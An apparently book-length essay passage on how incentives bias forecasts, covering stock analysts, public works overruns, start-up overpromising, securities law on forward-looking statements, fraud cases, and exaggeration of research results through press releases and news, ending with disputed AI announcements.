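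*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* raises a different objection, that a forecaster may lean to one side because errors on that side do less harm. Suppose that, for the ten-year job, each year a forecast is too late does three times as much harm as each year it is too early. The best single date to plan for is then the one with a one-in-four chance of the job being finished sooner, which is about eight years. A forecaster who says "eight years" will usually be too early, even though she is honest and has judged the odds correctly. She could avoid the confusion by also stating the probabilities.

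Showing that incentives matter requires comparing people whose rewards differ, or seeing which forecasts bring rewards. Hong and Kubik did this in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) for stock analysts who predict companies' earnings, using data on 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They looked at analysts with at least three years' experience, and counted a move to one of the ten most prestigious houses as a promotion and a move out of them as a demotion. They gave each analyst an accuracy score, based on how she ranked against others covering the same companies, and an optimism score, the share of her forecasts above the average of the other analysts'.

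The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62 per cent more likely than others to move down to a lesser brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, optimism also helped careers. In a typical year about 2.7 per cent of analysts at lesser houses moved up, and the most optimistic tenth were 90 per cent more likely to do so, which makes their chance roughly 5 per cent. They were also 38 per cent less likely to move down. Hong and Kubik controlled for the year and for each analyst's experience, employer and number of companies followed. The least optimistic tenth did no worse than analysts in the middle, so the houses seem to have rewarded optimism without punishing caution.

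Brokerage houses have a reason to reward optimistic analysts, since hopeful forecasts help sell shares and win business from the companies covered. Hong and Kubik expected houses to reward optimism more when they had underwritten the company's shares. They found that pattern, but the evidence is weak by the usual statistical standards. During the boom of the late 1990s, accuracy mattered less than before, but the apparent rise in the reward for optimism could easily be chance.

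The study measures what employers rewarded, so it can't show that any analyst raised a forecast to get a better job. Employers may have promoted analysts who were sincerely optimistic, in which case selection alone would make the most prominent analysts too optimistic.

### When the same interest pushes both ways

Analysts' incentive to be optimistic doesn't last all year. Companies like high forecasts early on, to support the share price, but just before they announce their results they want a forecast they can beat. In 2004 Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki described how analysts "walk down" their forecasts over the year, from too high to slightly too low. The pattern was strongest where the company or its managers were about to sell shares, and so stood to gain from good news on the day of the announcement.

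Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose forecasts started high and ended low were more accurate and less likely to lose their jobs, whether or not their employer did investment banking. They suggest that these analysts please managers in return for better access to private information. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of honesty here, since an analyst may have become more accurate by biasing earlier forecasts to gain that access.

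The clearest comparison comes from analysts who cover banks, because a bank they cover can also be their next employer. Horton, Serafeim and Wu report in *Career concerns of banking analysts* that analysts' first earnings forecast of the year was relatively high, and their last relatively low, for banks that might hire them. The pattern was absent when the same analysts forecast the earnings of banks that were unlikely to hire them, so a cheerful temperament can't explain it. Analysts who biased their forecasts in this way more strongly were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

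According to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, analysts deliberately forecast too low so that their errors look steady, and analysts with steady errors are less likely to be demoted. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy, which gives them a reason to stay near the consensus. An analyst's interests can therefore favour a high forecast or a low one, depending on her experience, the month and whom she hopes to work for.

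### Railways, roads and honest optimism

The largest errors are in public works. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the cost estimates that officials had when they decided to build with the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth about 90 billion dollars in total. The estimates were too low in almost nine projects out of ten. Final costs averaged 28 per cent above the estimate overall, 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads. Estimates had not improved in seventy years.

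Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters misrepresent costs to get projects approved. The usual reply is that planners are honestly optimistic, but the optimizer's curse could also produce overruns. The sample contains only projects that went ahead, and officials are more likely to approve a project whose estimate happens to be low. Suppose they choose the lowest of three honest estimates, each with a standard deviation of 26 per cent, for schemes that would really cost the same. That estimate will on average be 0.85 × 26, or about 22 per cent, below the true cost, so the final bill will be about 28 per cent above the estimate. Selection alone could therefore produce the whole average overrun in the sample, even if the planners were honest. Real schemes differ more than these three, so selection probably explains less than the whole overrun, but it must explain some of it.

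The lack of improvement in estimates is the better evidence against innocent explanations. After seventy years of overruns, planners who wanted accurate estimates could have added a margin, whether optimism or selection caused the overruns. But a railway can take a decade to build, and the person who estimated its cost may have left long before the final cost is known, so honest planners may also learn slowly.

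In a 2005 study, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that nine out of ten rail forecasts had overestimated the number of passengers, and that trains carried on average about half as many as predicted. Road forecasts were often badly wrong too, but the errors went both ways, and average traffic was slightly higher than predicted. This difference fits the incentives, since a rail promoter usually needs a high passenger forecast to justify a large public grant, while many roads can win approval without one. The difference could also arise because a new railway has to draw people out of their cars, which is harder to predict than growth in existing traffic, but that difficulty alone would not explain why nearly all the rail errors were overestimates.

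### What researchers would need to test AI forecasts

The average analyst in Hong and Kubik's data followed about nine companies and learned within the year whether her forecasts were right. Someone who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2035 will get one answer at most, and a single miss could be bad luck rather than bias. People may also disagree over whether artificial general intelligence has arrived.

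Stakes are also harder to measure for AI forecasters than for stock analysts. Hong and Kubik could see which analysts moved to a better brokerage house, and Horton and colleagues could tell which banks might hire an analyst. A founder's shares in an AI company are a clear stake, but a researcher's stake may consist of job prospects, grants or standing among colleagues, which leave no comparable record and can bias forecasts in different directions.

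The banking study compared forecasts made by the same analyst. Comparing people inside AI companies with people outside them is a weaker test, because insiders have also seen unreleased models, so an earlier forecast from them may reflect that knowledge as much as their financial stake. A better test would compare one person's predictions of next year's benchmark scores and release dates for her own employer and for its rivals, since these predictions resolve quickly.

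## Why do start-ups promise products sooner than they can deliver them?

Start-ups are a good place to look for incentive bias because their founders own shares whose price depends on what investors expect, and the dates they promise usually fall within a few years, so anyone can check them. Investors also have their own reasons to like bold promises.

Many technology start-ups get their money from venture capital funds. A fund raises money from pension funds, universities and rich families, and buys stakes in young companies that banks consider too risky to lend to. It usually has about ten years to sell the stakes and return the money, and its managers typically keep about a fifth of any profit. Most of the companies return little or nothing, so a few large successes have to cover the losses.

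### Why a fund may prefer the long shot

Suppose a fund puts £1 million into each of twenty companies. Each has a 50 per cent chance of returning three times the money, and otherwise returns nothing. On average ten succeed and the fund gets back £30 million, or one and a half times what it spent. Over ten years that is about 4 per cent a year before fees. A pension fund that invested in it could probably have earned more by buying ordinary shares.

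Now suppose that each company has a 5 per cent chance of returning a hundred times the money. On average one succeeds, and the fund gets back £100 million, a return of about 17 per cent a year. There is a 36 per cent chance that all twenty fail and the fund loses everything, but a pension fund that backs many such funds can absorb that loss. The managers like the second portfolio even more, because they share the gains but not the losses. Their share, a fifth of the profit, averages about £17 million in the second portfolio and about £2 million in the first.

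This changes what Corrin's founder should pitch. If she offers to make batteries for forklift trucks, with an even chance of tripling the fund's money, the fund will turn her down. If she offers to put a five-minute battery in every car, it may invest. She can pitch the bigger plan without saying anything false. In principle, she could tell the fund that the plan has a 95% chance of failing and still be its best investment. But her engineers and suppliers will hear those odds too, and would be frightened off.

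Nobody can tell a 5 per cent chance of success from a 1 per cent chance in a company that has never sold anything. At 1 per cent, a hundredfold return only gives the fund its money back on average, and investing in the forklift batteries would have been better. So the founder gains a lot by making a 1 per cent chance sound like 5 per cent, and the fund has little evidence to correct her.

### What an early date is worth

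Investors value a company with no sales by the sales it expects to make, and they value distant sales much less than near ones. Suppose they think Corrin will be worth £400 million once its battery is on sale, and they want a return of 40 per cent a year to cover the risk. In 2020, with the battery due in 2025, the company is worth 400 ÷ 1.4⁵, or about £74 million. If the battery is due in 2031, the company is worth 400 ÷ 1.4¹¹, or about £10 million. To raise £5 million, the founder would have to sell about 7 per cent of Corrin in the first case and half of it in the second.

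Investors ask for returns as high as 40 per cent partly because they expect founders to be too hopeful. They therefore undervalue a founder who forecasts honestly, just as the market undervalues an honest manager in Stein's model of inflated earnings.

Funds also rarely hand over all the money at once. They pay for a year or two of work, then decide whether to buy more shares when the company reaches a milestone, such as a battery cell that survives a thousand fast charges. This limits their losses and gives them something definite to check, but it also gives the founder a new reason to name an early date every time the money runs low. Suppose the cell will take two years. If she asks for two years' money now, she has to sell more shares while they are cheap. If she promises the cell in eighteen months and misses, she has to raise the next round just after failing the test, perhaps at a lower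 share price. She may then be tempted to report a cell that survived a thousand slower charges and let investors overlook the difference.

Garud, Schildt and Lant (2014) argue in *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* that a new company has no record, so its founder wins credibility by telling a plausible story about its future. Investors and customers then judge the company by that story. New ventures seldom go as planned, so the story that made the company credible later makes it look unreliable, and the founder has to revise it without seeming to have misled anyone. In 2024, Corrin's founder might say that the company is really about materials, and that its first customers will be makers of power tools. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a founder's later promises deserve more suspicion than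 her first. In 2020 Corrin's founder could have said 2031 and looked for more patient investors, but by 2024 she has staff to pay and a date to defend.

### Do founders believe their own forecasts?

The reasons given so far would apply even to founders who lied about when their product would be ready, but surveys suggest that many founders believe their own promises.

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a May 1985 survey of 2,994 members of an American small-business federation who had recently become owners, typically about a year before. On average, they put the odds that their own business would succeed at 8.1 in 10. When then asked about "any business like yours", they gave an average of 5.9. A third of the owners gave themselves 10 in 10, and only 5 per cent thought their chances were worse than those of similar businesses. Earlier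 studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner.

Poorly prepared owners were as hopeful as well-prepared ones. Nine characteristics that should have given owners better reason for confidence, such as education, experience and starting capital, together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves.

These answers were probably sincere. The owners weren't asking the researchers for money, two-thirds of them had put at least $10,000 into the business, and half worked 60 hours a week or more. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice to themselves once they have made it. The comparison with survival rates is only a rough one, though, because the survey didn't define success, and an owner who sells at a profit counts as having left the business. Nearly half of the businesses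 were shops, and few shop owners had to promise anyone a new technology by a certain date.

Part of this optimism exists before people start businesses. *Self employment attracts the optimist* (2017), a blog post from the London School of Economics, reports that employees who later become self-employed already overestimate their chances of being better off more than other employees do. Their optimism grows when they start working for themselves and falls when they stop, though not to the level of people who were never self-employed. Self-employment therefore attracts optimists and makes them more optimistic, so researchers who studied only current founders would wrongly attribute all of their optimism to the job.

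Careful planning doesn't seem to cure this. Gavin Cassar (2010) followed Americans who were starting businesses and compared their expectations with what happened. They overestimated their chances of getting a business running, and those who succeeded overestimated its later sales and staff numbers. People who had drawn up projected financial statements overestimated their sales by more than the others did. This fits the planning fallacy, but it could also be that the most hopeful people are the keenest to draw up projections.

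Founders may also learn less from experience than one would hope. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, compared the odds of success that founders gave while trying to start a business with the odds they later remembered giving. Those who had given up remembered lower odds than they had stated. Founders who think they saw failure coming have little reason to trust their judgement less the next time.

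Incentives and sincere optimism can together explain why start-ups overpromise. A fund that wants a hundredfold return will tend to choose founders who believe they can deliver one, and those founders are more convincing than founders who are pretending.

### How late crowdfunded products arrive

Crowdfunding provides a rare record of both promised and actual delivery dates. On Kickstarter, people pay for a product before it exists, and its maker gives a delivery date. In *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, Mollick (2014) examined the 471 funded design and technology projects that had promised delivery before July 2012. His assistants could find out what had happened to 381 of them.

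Only 24.9 per cent of the projects delivered on time, and 33 per cent had yet to deliver. Those that delivered late were 2.4 months late on average, but this understates the delays because it leaves out every unfinished project. A product promised for June 2012, for example, was counted in the average only if it was no more than about a month late.

Outright failure was much rarer than delay. Of the 381 projects, three had refunded their backers and 11 had stopped answering them, a total of 3.6 per cent. The 11 had raised about $21,000, against nearly $4.5 million for the rest. Some of the unfinished projects presumably failed later. *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, Mollick's follow-up survey of 47,188 backers, found that about 9 per cent of funded projects never delivered, with a possible range of 5 to 14 per cent.

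So very few of these founders took the money with no intention of delivering, but a founder who does intend to deliver can still knowingly promise a date that is a few months too early. Mollick considers whether founders overpromise on purpose, knowing that nobody will hold them to the date. He cites interviews by the news site CNNMoney with the makers of the 50 best-funded projects, who blamed manufacturing problems, shipping, certification and changes of scale. He concludes that complexity and surprises are probably the better explanation. The interviews are weak evidence for this, since a founder who had knowingly promised too early a date would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

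The pattern of delays is better evidence. Projects that raised ten times their goal were half as likely to have delivered at any given time as projects that just met it. Their founders had set the date before they knew how much money would come in, and making 10,000 watches is a different job from making 1,000. Crowdfunded founders also have to set a budget and a date before they learn from the work, whereas other founders can change their plans as they go. Both facts fit honest misjudgement. But it's also possible that the most exaggerated promises raised the most money. Mollick didn't test whether an earlier date attracts more backers.

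### Why investors put up with early dates

Professional investors may not be the strictest judges of a founder's dates, because whether they lose money when a product doesn't arrive depends on when they sell.

Suppose a fund paid £2 million for a fifth of Corrin. Two years later a new investor, who believes the battery will be on sale in 2025, buys new shares at a price that values the company at £50 million. The new shares reduce the first fund's stake to 16 per cent, but it can now report a holding worth £8 million, four times what it paid, although Corrin hasn't sold a battery. Fund managers usually have to raise their next fund before they have sold most of the companies in the current one, so a gain on paper is very useful to them. If they then sell the stake in 2024, to a larger company or on the stock market, the buyer will be holding the shares when it becomes clear that the battery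 won't be ready until 2031.

In each of these sales, though, the buyer would lose by believing a false date. Buyers therefore check a company's claims before investing, a process called due diligence. They might have an outside laboratory test the cell, or telephone the car maker that is supposed to have ordered it. Funds also invest alongside one another repeatedly, and a fund that passes bad companies on to others will find fewer partners. A founder who hopes to start a second company has some reason to make credible promises about the first.

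Venture capitalists may not take written promises very seriously. Kirsch, Goldfarb and Gera (2009) studied hundreds of funding requests sent to one American venture firm and found that the contents of the business plans had little to do with which companies got money. If that is typical, the calculation about Corrin overstates what a founder gains by writing 2025 in a plan, though she may still gain by saying it convincingly in person.

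Amateur backers also make some checks. Mollick found that among Kickstarter projects seeking at least $5,000, leaving out a video cut an average project's chance of getting funded by 26 per cent, and a spelling mistake cut it by 13 per cent. A good video shows that a founder has prepared her pitch, but a backer can learn very little from it about her factory.

Founders risk their reputations less by promising unrealistic dates than by stealing. A founder who misses a date can nearly always blame bad luck, and investors readily forgive a late product if they made money. Due diligence also takes time, and when many funds are competing to invest in the same few companies, a fund that asks for another month of tests may lose the deal.

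### Where the law draws the line

American securities law gives founders a good deal of room in what they say. If Corrin's founder says "we are going to change how the world drives", a court will probably treat it as puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. If she says that her cell has survived a thousand fast charges when she knows it failed after forty, she commits fraud, because she has knowingly misstated a fact that matters to investors. A promised date falls between the two, because it concerns the future but is specific enough for people to rely on.

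Congress gave forecasts some protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements. *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, in the U.S. Code, includes revenue projections and product plans among them. Investors who sue over a forecast will lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the person who made it actually knew it was false. The section creates no duty to update forecasts.

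Since either defence is enough, the law, read literally, would protect a company with good warnings even if its chief executive privately expected the product six years later than promised. Courts have narrowed this somewhat by holding that a warning isn't meaningful if it describes something that has already gone wrong as only a risk.

Most start-ups can't use this safe harbour because it covers only companies that already file reports with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A parallel section of the U.S. Code, for claims under the Securities Exchange Act, has the same limit. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so it gives no defence against the SEC or a prosecutor. It also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public, unless the SEC makes a rule to include them. These terms are from the government's August 2025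 printing of the statute.

A private company has to rely on an older doctrine that judges developed, under which a forecast "bespeaks caution" if enough warnings accompany it. According to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, this doctrine protects private companies as well as public ones, but generally only if they made the forecast without intending to deceive. So if Corrin's founder gives investors a date of 2025 that she believes, along with a page of sensible warnings, she is probably protected. But the warnings shouldn't protect her if somebody finds that she had the internal schedule that ends in 2031.

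These rules affect where the public sees early delivery dates. The law professor Amanda Rose writes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies making an initial public offering don't publish projections because the risk of liability is too great. Companies could also go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a listed shell that exists only to buy a private business. The safe harbour didn't exclude mergers, and SPACs routinely published their targets' projections. In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that removed the safe harbour for SPACs.

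### Theranos, Nikola and "AI washing"

The best-known prosecutions mostly concern claims about what a product could already do. Theranos, founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, raised more than $700 million after claiming that it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, its own analyser could do only a small number of the tests, and the company ran most tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes also falsely told investors that the American military was using its technology in Afghanistan. The complaint also cited a forecast that the company would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when it took in little more than $100,000. The SEC could attack that forecast because so little of the business behind it existed. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than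 eleven years in prison.

Investors could have caught much of this through due diligence, but the largest included the media owner Rupert Murdoch and the Walton and DeVos families, who were not specialists in medical testing.

Trevor Milton, the founder of truck maker Nikola, said that its first electric truck was fully functioning when it was not. The company later published a video that appeared to show the truck driving along a road, but it was rolling down a slope. Nikola went public through a SPAC in June 2020, and many small investors bought the shares. A jury convicted Milton of fraud in October 2022 and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while his appeal was pending.

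Since 2024 American authorities have brought similar cases over "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of artificial intelligence. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the great majority of orders.

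Albert Saniger's case is the closest to an ordinary start-up's overpromise. His shopping app, Nate, was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. He had raised more than $40 million when federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025. They alleged that the app completed effectively none of its purchases automatically and that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. According to the prosecutors, Nate had hired engineers and was trying to build the technology. If Saniger had told investors that people were doing the work and that software would take over within two years, he would probably have broken no law, even if the software had taken ten.

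## Where does exaggeration enter between a research result and the news?

Start-up founders usually make their promises to investors themselves, but a scientific result reaches the public through several people, any of whom can exaggerate it. A person who predicts when a technology will arrive usually starts from what she believes it can do now. If the news has exaggerated that, her date will probably be too early, even if she gains nothing from an early date.

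Suppose a psychologist finds that, among 3,000 older people, those who eat walnuts every day do better on memory tests. The walnuts may do nothing, because people who buy them may also be richer and healthier. To get money for the study, she had told a funder that new ways to prevent dementia were urgently needed. In her paper's abstract, she writes that walnuts may protect memory, because she wants a good journal to accept the paper and colleagues to cite it. The university's press officer wants newspapers to mention the university, so he writes in the press release that walnuts do protect memory. A journalist with three more stories to write that day works from the release and wants people to click on hers, so she writes a headline telling them to eat walnuts to avoid dementia. Each writer changes only a few words, but a reader ends up buying walnuts for a benefit the study didn't show.

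### Promotional words in grant proposals

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 summaries of medical research projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1985 to 2020. They looked for adjectives that a writer could delete, or replace with a neutral word, without losing information. They found 139, including "novel", "unprecedented" and "dire", whose use had changed significantly, with 130 becoming more common and nine rarer. The share of summaries containing at least one rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020.

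Longer summaries have more room for promotional words, but these words also more than doubled as a share of the text, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words, according to *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). The count includes some uses that aren't hype, because Millar and colleagues kept an adjective on the list if more than 30 per cent of its uses were promotional. Applicants are also partly doing what the NIH asks, since it tells them that reviewers will score the "significance" and "innovation" of their projects.

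Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications, so they couldn't tell whether promotional words help. Peng and colleagues had both funded and rejected proposals. They counted the same 139 words in 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, and in 3,210 that one American university had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. About one word in every hundred was promotional in a typical proposal, and funded proposals used more of these words than rejected ones. In the Danish data, one extra promotional word per hundred was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of funding, after controls for factors such as the applicant's age, citations and earlier grants. For a typical proposal, that corresponds to a chance of about 20 per cent instead of about 15 per cent.

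This doesn't show that promotional words caused proposals to be funded. People with better ideas may write about them more confidently, and reviewers may be responding to the ideas. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty, and led to papers in more highly cited journals. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* concludes that the words mainly reflect real innovation, which helps a proposal win. However, in the Danish data, a proposal's measured novelty did not predict funding, so that kind of novelty can't explain the link. Applicants with good mentors might learn both to design sound studies and to write in the expected style, and the controls would only partly account for this.

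Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms. A language model trained to rate the tone of scientific text then scored about nine in ten of the American proposals as less positive, but human reviewers might not have noticed the difference. A better test would be to send reviewers the same proposal in two wordings. Even if the words don't help, an applicant might be unwise to drop them when nearly every funded rival uses them, just as one manager in Stein's model can't safely stop inflating earnings while the others continue.

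### Spin in the abstract

Researchers spend weeks polishing a proposal before they write up their results. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* suggests that they may reuse the proposal's wording, including its promotional phrases, in the paper.

For *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched a database of biomedical papers for 25 positive words, such as "promising", "robust" and "groundbreaking". The share of records with at least one of these words in the title or abstract rose almost ninefold, from 2 per cent between 1974 and 1980 to 17.5 per cent in 2014. The share with negative words, such as "disappointing", rose from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent. The same positive words became only 46 per cent more common in published books between 1975 and 2009, so changes in English don't fully explain the rise. *Increasing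 Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* (Halvorson, Wong and Feeley, 2024) found that the share of abstracts with a promotional word from Millar's list rose from 67 per cent in 1985 to 92.5 per cent in 2020.

Vinkers and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that scientists feel they must exaggerate to get published. They admit that they did not examine the words in context or measure the pressure to publish, and that research may have improved. "Robust" can also simply describe a statistical method.

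Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, compared the abstracts of 70 randomised trials with the trial data to see whether they claimed too much. They looked for "spin", which they defined as reporting that emphasises the benefit of the new treatment, intentionally or not. For example, a drug may fail the main test of a trial while the abstract dwells on a subgroup of patients who did well.

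Spin appeared in the conclusions of 40 per cent of the abstracts and in 47 per cent of the press releases. The release had spin in 26 of the 28 cases where the abstract did, but in only 7 of the 42 where the abstract did not. In the news stories found for 41 of the trials, almost all the spin was already in the abstract. The raters agreed only moderately on what counted as spin, but their disagreements are unlikely to explain a pattern this strong.

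Spin was about as common in press releases about trials with some commercial funding (45 per cent) as in releases about other trials (49 per cent). It was also as common in releases that press officers wrote as in those that other people wrote. Seventy trials are too few to rule out a modest effect of commercial funding, but about half of the spin was in releases about trials that had none.

### What press releases add

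Yavchitz and colleagues asked whether abstracts went beyond the data. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared press releases and news stories with the papers they described. They collected all 462 press releases about published health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers and 668 news stories. A release that faithfully repeated an exaggerated paper counted as accurate, so their figures measure only the exaggeration that press releases and news stories added.

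They coded three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that was more direct than any in the paper, causal claims from correlations that were stronger than the paper's, and claims about people based on results from animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale that ran through "associated with", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases".

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
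|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Non-human results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

News was about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate a causal claim when the press release had done so (81 per cent against 18 per cent). For advice it was over three times as likely, and for non-human studies about nine times, although the last figure rests on only 48 releases. The odds ratio of 20 for causal claims is larger than four and a half because it compares odds, about 4.3 to 1 against 0.22 to 1, rather than probabilities.

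Journalists added some of the exaggeration. Multiplying the rates by the numbers of stories suggests that, of the roughly 105 stories that overstated a cause, about 75 followed a release that also overstated it and about 30 followed a release that didn't. Sumner and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, since a paper that is easy to misread could mislead the press officer and the journalist separately. But other research shows that journalists rely heavily on releases. Sumner and colleagues hold scientists mostly responsible because scientists usually approve releases before they go out, and they blame competition between universities for encouraging the exaggeration.

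*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The link held for causal claims, which news stories exaggerated 82 per cent of the time when the press release did and 16 per cent when it did not. It also held for claims about people based on non-human studies, where the figures were 72 and 9 per cent. It did not hold for advice, possibly because the coding was crude. If a study linked chocolate to good health and the press officer sensibly warned people not to eat too much of it, the warning counted as exaggeration.

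The share of releases that applied non-human results to people fell from 36 to 21 per cent between the two studies. Bratton and colleagues suggest that some universities had written this way to avoid revealing their animal laboratories, and had since signed an agreement to be open about them. In those cases, what looked like hype would have had a different motive.

### Does exaggeration win more coverage?

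Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerating in a press release helps get a study into the news, though press officers presumably do it because they think it helps. Among releases that overstated a causal claim, 57 per cent got at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. The gap was also seven percentage points for releases that exaggerated advice and for those that exaggerated what non-human studies showed about people. Each gap could easily be due to chance.

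Exaggeration may still win some coverage, since the data on causes are compatible with a gain of up to 22 points. In the replication by Bratton and colleagues, the gaps were 12, 1 and 9 points, again too small to rule out chance, but all six gaps across the two studies favour the exaggerated releases. They also cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. A modest gain therefore looks more plausible than none. It may not be worth the risk to a university's reputation, and press officers may be responding to a much smaller reward than they imagine.

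Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to answer this question with an experiment. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. One group received suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, another a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect, and a third both. The control group received only a harmless change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

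News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the press release's claims, and in 52 per cent when they had not. This small gain is fragile, because most of it came from releases that got both kinds of suggestion (62 per cent), while those that got only the corrected claims did slightly worse than the control group (49 per cent). The experiment was unlikely to find a larger effect, because many press offices had already become cautious before the researchers suggested anything. Among releases about observational studies, 91 per cent ended up with a cautious main claim when the researchers had stepped in, compared with 82 per cent when they had not.

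The differences are much larger if we ignore the random groups and compare releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence in 60 per cent of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32 per cent when it didn't. That gap could reflect other differences between careful and careless press offices. Such differences are less likely to explain the result for caveats. When the release included a caveat about cause and effect, 20 per cent of stories did too, compared with fewer than 1 per cent when it didn't. Caution didn't appear to reduce coverage. In the random comparison, 55 per cent of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had tried to correct their claims.

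Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causes less often after a 2014 study of health news was published. Embarrassment over that study may have led some press offices to change, but there is no comparison with what would have happened without it.

Earlier work by Adams and colleagues found that readers didn't consistently distinguish "linked to" from "might increase", but did distinguish both from "increases". So our psychologist misled few people when she wrote that walnuts "may protect" memory, and the press officer misled many more by deleting "may". Yavchitz and colleagues also asked pairs of assessors to judge treatments from different documents. Those who read the full papers judged 54 per cent of the treatments beneficial, compared with 79 per cent for those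 who had only the press releases.

### Do the findings carry over to AI?

Most of this evidence concerns health research, which may be unusual. Newspapers want health advice for their readers, and the temptation to apply mouse results to people doesn't arise in physics. But promotional language also appears outside medicine. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, studied 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, more than three-quarters of them outside health and medicine. Using about two extra promotional words in an abstract was associated with 9 to 14 per cent more citations a year and 5 to 11 per cent more mentions online. As with grants, important findings may simply attract both strong words and attention. Nearly half the papers were in biology, so this is still only indirect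 evidence about AI.

News about AI can also skip several steps between the research and the public. An AI company may do the research, announce it and sell the product, and an executive can post a result on social media before any independent scientist has reviewed it. Two disputed announcements show how exaggeration can enter, but not how often it does, because the disputes made them well known.

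In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke credited OpenAI's model GPT-5 with work on ten of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know about the papers.

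The exaggeration entered when "listed as open" became "previously unsolved", a change about as small as deleting "may" from the walnut release. The Decoder noted that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Weil later deleted his post. It is useful for a model to find forgotten papers, and the mistake isn't evidence about whether later models can solve open problems. The mistake was unusually easy to catch because the person who kept the list was reading the posts, whereas the walnut claim might survive for years until somebody paid for a trial.

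On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered what the company called a novel enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of these enzymes. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

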